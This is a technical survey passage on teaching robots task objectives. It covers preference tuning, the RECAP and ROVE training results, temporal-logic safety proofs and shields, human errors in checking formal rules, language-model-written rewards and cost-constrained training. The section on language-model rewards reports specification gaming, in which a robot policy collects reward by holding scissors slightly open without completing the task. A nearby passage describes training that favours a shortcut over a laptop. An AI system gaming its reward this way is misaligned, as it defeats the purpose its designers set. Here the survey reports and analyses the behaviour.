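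Preference tuning is another way to improve such a model. *GRAPE* (2024) applies *direct preference optimisation*, a method also used for language models. As Amin and colleagues describe it, the robot tries pick-and-place tasks, and human preferences between its attempts train the policy. The formula resembles direct preference training from an earlier section, but measures how far each attempt's log-probability has moved from that of the original model:

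P(1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [(L₁ − L₁ original) − (L₂ − L₂ original)]))

If training raises the preferred attempt's log-probability by 1 and lowers the other's by 2, the bracket is 3. With β = 0.5, the predicted probability of the person's choice rises from 50% to 82%. Measuring changes from the original model discourages the policy from forgetting what it learned in pre-training.

This needs the probability of each action, which is easy to compute if a model picks actions from a fixed list. π\*0.6 generates continuous movements by *flow matching*, a relative of diffusion, and has no simple formula for their probability. PHIL avoids the problem by using the policy's imitation error instead, and RECAP by adding a label to ordinary imitation. A comparison also records only which of two attempts is better, whereas RECAP's value function labels every second of both.

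### Espresso, laundry and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on robots with two arms and three cameras. Making an espresso counted as a success if the robot finished within 200 seconds without a critical mistake, such as spilling the coffee. The robot had to fold, label and stack a box within 600 seconds. In the harder laundry task, the robot trained on 11 types of clothing, but the researchers measured its performance on button-up shirts, with a limit of 500 seconds.

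| Task | Rounds | Autonomous attempts per round | Attempts with corrections per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 2 | 300 | None |
| Diverse laundry | Not stated | 450 in total | 287 in total |
| Double espresso | 1 | 414 | 429 |
| Box assembly | 2 | 600 | 360 |

At up to 200 seconds each, the 843 espresso attempts would take at most about 47 hours. The 1,920 box attempts could take up to 320 hours, spread over three robots. People had to reset the scene and judge the result each time, and an expert had to supervise the attempts with corrections. The original demonstrations took additional time. Each round also took an average of about 200 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor. HIL-SERL needed far less practice, though its tasks were much shorter and less varied.

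The main comparison was with the same model trained on demonstrations, before it practiced. *Throughput*, the number of successful completions per hour, more than doubled for diverse laundry and espresso, and failures fell by about half. The final success rate was above 90% for every task except diverse laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, throughput rose by 50% over two rounds. Box assembly became slower after the first round, but its throughput doubled after the second.

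Much of this improvement must have come from speed. If halving the failures raises success from 80% to 90%, throughput increases by only an eighth. The company also claims in its post that the espresso success rate more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. Going from below 50% to above 90% would cut failures at least fivefold, not by half.

Two other ways of using the same data and value function did much worse than RECAP on T-shirts and shorts. One gave more weight to actions with a high advantage, which produced a slow policy. The other was a version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which the researchers had to restrict to small changes to keep it stable. RECAP itself did worse on this task without the robot's own attempts. The paper describes no corrections for the task, so this result doesn't show how practice compares with them.

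In another test, a T-shirt counted as correctly folded only if its collar faced up, and the researchers laid the shirt out in a way that often made the earlier policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The 2025 paper's main text says that this required no corrections, but its appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections. The test therefore shows that RECAP can remove a specific fault, but it doesn't clearly show that practice alone is enough.

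The company took all these measurements itself, using human raters to judge success, and tested each policy in the setting where it had practised. The robots also made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours. Those runs are impressive, but they had no comparison, so they don't show how much RECAP contributed.

### What other groups have found

*RePO-VLA* (2026) notes that RECAP's official code and trained model were not available when the paper was submitted. Other groups have therefore tested their own versions of the method, often on weaker models, rather than repeating the company's experiments. RLinf's open-source version, *RECAP*, runs on the earlier model π0.5 and learns only from existing recordings.

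Results with RECAP vary. In *SimPT*'s simulated tests, standard RECAP raised the score from 66.6 to 76.5. In *RECAP-Ψ*, a Stanford course project, Pythireddi applied the method to an open humanoid model with 500 attempts and clearly beat imitation of the same data. The value function was mediocre, scoring 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so even rough labels can apparently be useful. In *Mulligan* (2026), by contrast, RECAP did worse than another learning method in every simulated comparison.

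The largest test on physical robots is *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026). In it, RECAP had one round of practice, using data from several robots and human corrections. Based on the reported averages, its success rate over five tasks rose from 81% to about 86%, but success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box fell from 79.2% to 75.0%.

The study's own method reached 97.3% on average. It imitates only successful attempts, concentrating on moments that resemble those just before a failure, and needs no value function or further corrections. But its best phone-packaging result, 98.3%, took 96 robots, and with eight robots performance was worse after practice than before. RECAP was also the method the study compared with its own, and at Physical Intelligence it had taken a second round of RECAP to improve box assembly much. The tests confirm that advantage conditioning can help,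 but not that it will usually double throughput.

RECAP may not require a separate policy for each task. *SOP* (2026) used it to train one policy on several shop-restocking tasks. The shared policy matched a specialist at restocking a freezer, with 75% success, and came close at restocking an open cooler, with 80% against the specialist's 86%. Live in the Future reports that π0.7, Physical Intelligence's later general model, matched the company's specialists at making coffee, folding laundry and assembling boxes, though this result, too, comes from the company. π0.7's training data included robots' own attempts, with information about the speed and quality of each.

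### When the expert's correction is clumsy

Treating every correction as a good example is riskier with a humanoid robot. An operator in a motion-capture suit has to match the robot's posture before taking over, and can't feel what its fingers touch. *ROVE* (2026), by XPENG Robotics and several universities, reports that even skilled operators often begin by hesitating or pulling the hand back.

ROVE therefore divides each takeover into *adaptation*, while the operator is still adjusting, and *recovery*, once the task starts progressing again. It applies the failure penalty at the end of adaptation, even if the operator later completes the task. The robot's mistake then counts as a failure, whereas RECAP's reward has no penalty for needing a takeover. ROVE also labels the operator's actions by their advantage, as it does the robot's.

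ROVE's value function is deliberately optimistic. Suppose half the recordings from some situation go on to score −100 and the other half −500. An ordinary value function would predict the average, −300. ROVE weights errors by 0.7 when the outcome is better than predicted and by 0.3 when it is worse, which raises the prediction to −220. An action that leads to an average outcome then falls below the prediction, so the policy learns to prefer the better recoveries. The value function also learns from 180 videos per task of people doing the task with their own hands, half of which show failures.

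Over three rounds, the robot's success rate rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread into a toaster. Training started with about 220 demonstrations per task, and each round added 69 to 104 attempts. HG-DAgger, which imitated all the takeovers, often copied the hesitation in them and did worse than a policy trained only on demonstrations, so imitating bad corrections can be worse than having no corrections at all.

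ROVE also had a higher average success rate than RECAP, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hesitation. The version of RECAP in this test used ROVE's reward and automatically labelled only the recovery part positive. A separate test moved the penalty to the start of the takeover, so that the value function treated adaptation as part of the recovery. Success at erasing the whiteboard fell from 65% to 50%, a difference of three attempts with 20 per condition.

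### Where the objective is now

The reward formula in RECAP contains only time and success, with nothing specific to folding a shirt, and the instruction only names the task. The person who judges the attempt therefore decides what counts as a properly folded shirt. In the collar test, a stricter definition of success was enough to change how the robot folded.

A person could teach the robot to keep a mug away from a laptop in the same way, by marking every attempt that crosses the laptop as a failure. The value function could then learn that moving towards the laptop is bad, without an engineer supplying a laptop feature. But the person would have to watch the whole route and apply the rule every time. If they only checked that the mug had reached the table, training would favour the shortcut across the laptop, as with HIL-SERL.

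The expert who takes over and the person who judges the results may disagree about what the robot should do. For example, the expert might always steer around the laptop, while the person judging the results ignores the route. The detour gets a positive label because an expert chose it, but the robot's shortcut can also get one because it is fast. If it does, the policy learns that both routes are good.

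A single success label also can't indicate how serious a failure is. Running out of time and hitting someone's hand receive the same penalty, and a near miss receives none if the attempt succeeds. The next section covers training under explicit safety constraints, which treats such harm separately from success.

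## Formal specifications: guarantees, human checking and combination with learned objectives

None of the teaching methods so far can guarantee that the robot won't hurt anyone. A temporal-logic rule can support such a guarantee. An engineer writes "always stay at least 30 cm from the person", and a program builds a controller that provably obeys this rule, as long as the program's model of the robot and its surroundings is right.

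### What a proof covers

This approach is called *correct-by-construction* control. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues describe it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) as a game between the controller and its surroundings. On each turn, the surroundings do anything the model allows, and then the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the robot breaks the rule. The program finds the situations from which the controller can avoid losing, whatever the surroundings do, and keeps the robot within them.

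The controller has to plan ahead. Suppose the arm with the mug is moving toward a person at 50 cm per second, chooses an action every tenth of a second and needs 12.5 cm to brake gently. At 45 cm from the person, it is well outside the 30 cm minimum. But another step at full speed would bring it to 40 cm, and braking would then bring it to 27.5 cm, which breaks the rule. The controller therefore allows another step at full speed only if the distance is at least 47.5 cm.

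For the full mug rule from the first section, the proof and its assumptions might look like this:

| Condition | What the proof shows | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt of at most 10° | The arm never tilts the gripper further | The mug doesn't slip, and the angle sensor is accurate |
| At least 30 cm from the person | The arm always brakes in time | The arm brakes as modelled, and the person stays still |
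| On the table within 20 seconds | The arm always arrives in time | Nothing blocks the way |

If the person leans 10 cm towards the arm while it brakes, the distance can shrink to 20 cm. The engineer could change the model so that the person can move too. But if the person can reach out faster than the arm can back away, no controller can keep the distance, and the program will find no solution. The engineer would learn this before the robot is switched on, and could then choose a rule the robot can obey, such as standing still whenever someone is within 30 cm.

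A proof has the advantage of covering every situation the model allows, including those nobody has tested. HIL-SERL's policies succeeded in all 100 tests, but a policy that fails 3% of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 100 tests in a row. However, Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently faithful and precise model is hard to obtain, and that the computation becomes too hard for complex systems.

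A proof also can't show that the engineer chose the right rule. A mug filled to the brim spills before it tilts 10°, and the rule has no condition for the laptop. Someone has to notice these problems by reading the rule.

### Can people check a rule?

Researchers often claim that people can easily interpret formal rules. In *STL* ("Surprisingly Tricky Logic", 2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim, none of which had tested it on anyone but its own authors.

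They then ran a test with 62 adults, some from the general public and some from research groups in formal methods, the field that studies such specifications. The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. Each participant judged 30 cases, each with a starting position and a rule for blue's movements in signal temporal logic. There were three possible answers:

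- Every plan that satisfies the rule wins the game.
- No plan can satisfy the rule.
- Some plans satisfy the rule but lose.

Participants received a bonus for each correct answer but averaged only 45% correct, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would have scored 33%, and approving every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%, since half of the rules were valid.

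People did tend to approve rules. They usually recognised valid ones, but when a rule allowed a losing plan, they misjudged it more often than not. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. This habit is dangerous in a safety check, because someone checking the mug rule might picture the arm taking a sensible route, see that the rule allows it, and never think of the route over the laptop.

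Participants who knew more about formal methods did somewhat better, but the 13 familiar with the field were just as confident when wrong as when right. In some cases, participants saw the rule as indented English text or a decision tree instead of a formula. They preferred the English text, but format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't explain all the errors.

A grid game with a short introduction is very different from an engineer's daily work, and Siu and colleagues don't apply their numbers directly to real robots. Practice with one system would probably help people check its specifications, but most mobile robots need more complicated rules than the game's and must deal with people who move. The study also didn't test how well people check a reward formula or a learned reward, so it doesn't show that these alternatives are easier to check.

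### Mistakes in writing rules

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied linear temporal logic, a variant whose basic statements are either true or false. They asked students in a logic course and researchers who already knew the logic to translate between English and formulas.

| Group | Errors when writing a formula | Errors when reading a formula |
|---|---|---|
| Students, 2021 | 47% | 23% |
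| Researchers, 2021 | 28% | 15% |
| Students, 2022 | 47% | 24% |

The most common error in writing specifications was leaving out "always". In this logic, "the mug is level" without the "always" operator, G, applies only to the first moment, so a robot could satisfy it and still tip the mug over a second later.

Students also misread "until". The rule "hold the mug still until the person moves away" requires the person to move away eventually, which the robot can't ensure. Half of the students in 2021 and nine of the 11 in 2022 missed this requirement in at least one formula they read.

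These error rates are probably higher than those for everyday formulas, because the researchers chose questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round. But professionals make such mistakes too. The study began after two of the researchers heard a talk on robot planning that introduced the logic with an error, which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. The epoxy-floor formula in the first section also had its "not" in the wrong place.

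Siu and colleagues recommend showing people examples of behaviour alongside the rule, or asking them which of several rules is right. Checking a rule would then be more like comparing clips, and people would likewise miss any fault that the examples didn't reveal.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions, as the first section described. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the rewards from two such systems, Eureka and the newer URDP, go wrong on 20 simulated tasks for robot hands.

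| Result of training on the reward | Eureka | URDP |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and success both stay near zero | 21.2% | 12.6% |
| The policy earns a high reward but fails the task | 10.4% | 4.7% |

The second failure is *specification gaming*. In one task, the hands had to open a pair of scissors. The language model included a reward for open scissors, and the policy kept collecting it by holding them slightly open. In another, the hands had to lift a pot. A reward for lifting speed seemed relevant, but it fluctuated so much that the policy learned nothing.

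Yang and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so their figures for Eureka need independent confirmation. They also counted all the rewards each system generated. Eureka tests its candidates and builds on the better ones, so its final rewards should fail less often. But someone has to provide the measure of task success that Eureka uses to select them.

Their own method first learns from other tasks which measurements affect success, then instructs the language model to leave the rest out of the reward. On six new tasks, policies trained on these rewards succeeded about 85% of the time without any rounds of revision, compared with 9% when the language model had to guess which measurements mattered.

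They also used the rewards to score recordings of people operating a real robot. The rewards ranked a successful attempt above a failed one in 96.5% of pairs, compared with 53.9% for rewards written without this guidance. But they didn't train a policy on the real robot, and the Feeding experiment showed that a reward can rank recordings well and still produce bad behaviour when used for training.

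### Comparisons inside a fixed rule

People can also prefer unsafe behaviour. Some drivers, for example, would rather roll past a stop sign than stop. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that lets people's comparisons influence the behaviour without overriding the safety rules. An engineer writes the rules as a formula in signal temporal logic, and the comparisons only set weights inside it.

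The method builds on robustness, the margin by which a motion meets or misses a condition. If a rule joins two conditions with "and", its robustness is the smaller of the two margins. The weighted version first multiplies each margin by a positive number:

score = min(w₁ · margin₁, w₂ · margin₂)

"Always" takes the smallest weighted margin over time, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest. Suppose the mug has to stay at least 30 cm from the person and 10 cm from the laptop, and the robot considers three paths:

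| Path | Margin to person | Margin to laptop | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 0.2 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 cm | 5 cm | 5 | 4 |
| B | 10 cm | 15 cm | 10 | 2 |
| C | −2 cm | 40 cm | −2 | −0.4 |

With equal weights, B is the best path. If the person prefers A because it stays further away from them, the program can choose weights of 0.2 and 1, which rank A first. (The smaller weight makes the distance to the person matter more, because the score is the lowest product.)

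Path C comes within 28 cm of the person, which breaks the rule and makes its margin negative. Multiplying that margin by a positive weight keeps it negative, so no set of weights can rank C above A or B. If the person prefers C anyway, the program can't fit that answer, so it fits as many of the others as it can.

Karagulle and colleagues tested the method with eight people and two simulated driving scenes, a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. In each scene, participants compared 50 pairs of trajectories that all obeyed the traffic rules. The method learned from 35 of these comparisons and predicted the other 15. They compared the method with the noisy-choice formula and a standard classifier. Using one participant's data from the stop-sign scene, they also tested whether each method ranked a car that obeyed the rule above one that broke it.

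| Test | Weighted rule | Noisy choice | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting comparisons, stop sign | 77.0% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Predicting comparisons, pedestrian crossing | 91.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Ranking the obedient car higher, after learning only from obedient cars | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| The same, after also learning from 50 pairs with a violation | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The fixed rule therefore did not reduce accuracy in predicting what people like. Its 100% in the last two rows follows from the proof, whereas the classifier's 100% is only a test result and might not hold for other violations. The third row is a harsh test of the alternatives, because their training data had no examples of a car breaking the rule. But data collected on real roads will often lack violations too, since recording them on purpose would be dangerous.

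The proof guarantees only a ranking. For safe behaviour, a planner must still find a path with a positive score and correctly predict how the robot will move. In *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025) added this planning step for a simulated robot that had to visit two regions while avoiding a third. The robot learned from only five comparisons, and reversing one answer changed its path.

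The 2025 method also searches for the best possible weights, whereas the earlier one tried 1,000 random sets. This search can take a lot of computation. In a larger test on Formula 1 data, the researchers limited the solver to four hours, so it wasn't guaranteed to find the best weights.

The weights can't make up for a missing rule, such as one about the laptop. Karagulle and colleagues say the main limitation is that an expert must write the formula, and suggest that language models could translate plain-language descriptions into temporal logic. Someone would then have to check the translations, and the capture-the-flag study suggests that people would approve too many faulty ones.

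### Shields that override unsafe actions

A *shield* is a separate program that prevents the robot from breaking a rule, while the robot can learn its task by any of the methods in the earlier sections. Alshiekh and colleagues build the shield by solving the game described above, but the model needs to cover only the parts of the world that matter for the rule. For example, a shield that keeps the arm away from a person needs the arm's speed and braking distance, but not how to grip a mug.

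They illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and the valve has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore doesn't let the learner open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could take the tank from 94 litres to its limit of 100. Below that level, the learner can look for the most energy-efficient way to run the tank, unless the water gets too low and the shield steps in again.

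A shield can work in two places:

- **Before the policy chooses.** The shield removes the unsafe actions, and the policy picks from the rest.
- **After the policy chooses.** The shield lets safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. This also works with a finished policy that no longer learns.

In the second arrangement, the shield can penalise the policy for proposing an unsafe action, so the policy can learn to avoid the action without carrying it out. The policy might still propose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay on. As *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the guarantee applies to the policy and the shield together.

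Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the robot never breaks the rule as long as the model is correct, and that the shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation under the model. Unlike comparisons or criticism, the shield protects people from the start of training, before the policy has learned anything.

The proof no longer applies once something happens that the model rules out. If the model assumes that a person will stay seated, but they stand up, the shield may still choose a sensible action, but nothing guarantees it. The shield also needs correct information about its surroundings. For a rule about laptops, that information probably comes from a neural network that recognises them in camera images, and the proof doesn't cover that network's mistakes.

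*VLSA* (2025) applies a similar idea to vision-language-action models, adding a layer of explicit safety constraints at runtime without retraining the model.

### Training under a cost limit

Many kinds of harm are difficult to put into a rule for a shield. Another option is to count harmful events during training and set a limit on them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, did this for vision-language-action models. They describe the task as a *constrained Markov decision process*, in which each step has a safety cost as well as a reward:

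maximise the average total reward, subject to average total cost ≤ d

The limit d is the highest average cost the designer will accept. A common way to train under such a limit is to subtract a penalty that adjusts itself:

training objective = average reward − λ · (average cost − d)

The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above the limit d and falls while it is below. Suppose touching a person has a cost of 1 and d is 0.1. If the robot touches someone in 30 of 100 attempts, the average cost is 0.3, so λ rises and the penalty for contact grows. Designers therefore don't have to guess how large the penalty should be, as they did for crashes in the hand-written driving rewards in the first section.

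But a policy that touches someone in ten of 100 attempts meets this limit. Setting d = 0 would allow no contact. However, training can only estimate the average from a limited number of attempts, and a rare accident may not occur in any of them.

Zhang and colleagues also searched for situations that provoke unsafe behaviour, so that rare dangers would be more likely to appear in training. On long tasks in which a mobile robot handles objects, they report that the total cost of safety violations was 83.58% lower than with the best earlier method, while task success rose by 3.85%. This shows that more safety doesn't have to mean less success. But about a sixth of the violation total remained, the results cover only particular tasks, and the method doesn't rule out a violation on the next attempt.

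*ShieldVLA* (2026) criticises this type of training because penalising the average cost often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its method trains a network to estimate from camera images whether the robot can still stay safe. The policy learns to pursue the task when the robot can stay safe, and to return to safety when it is near danger. On five benchmarks, the method had 57% lower safety costs than *SafeVLA* on average, and its success rate was 0.13 higher.

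These measurements also come from a competitor. Despite its name, *ShieldVLA* doesn't provide a shield's guarantee. The program that builds a shield uses a model to compute exactly which situations are safe, whereas *ShieldVLA*'s network learns to estimate this from a vision-language model's scores. If the vision-language model is wrong about how close a hand is to the arm, the network may learn to rate a dangerous position as safe.

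Cost limits also offer little protection early in training, because the policy learns that contact is penalized from attempts in which it touches someone. *SafeDojo* (2026) identifies unsafe exploration as a weakness of such methods and instead uses a video world model to predict the safety costs of the robot's actions. This could protect people and equipment, but only if the world model can predict accidents. *PlayWorld* found that models trained on human-collected data are weak at this.
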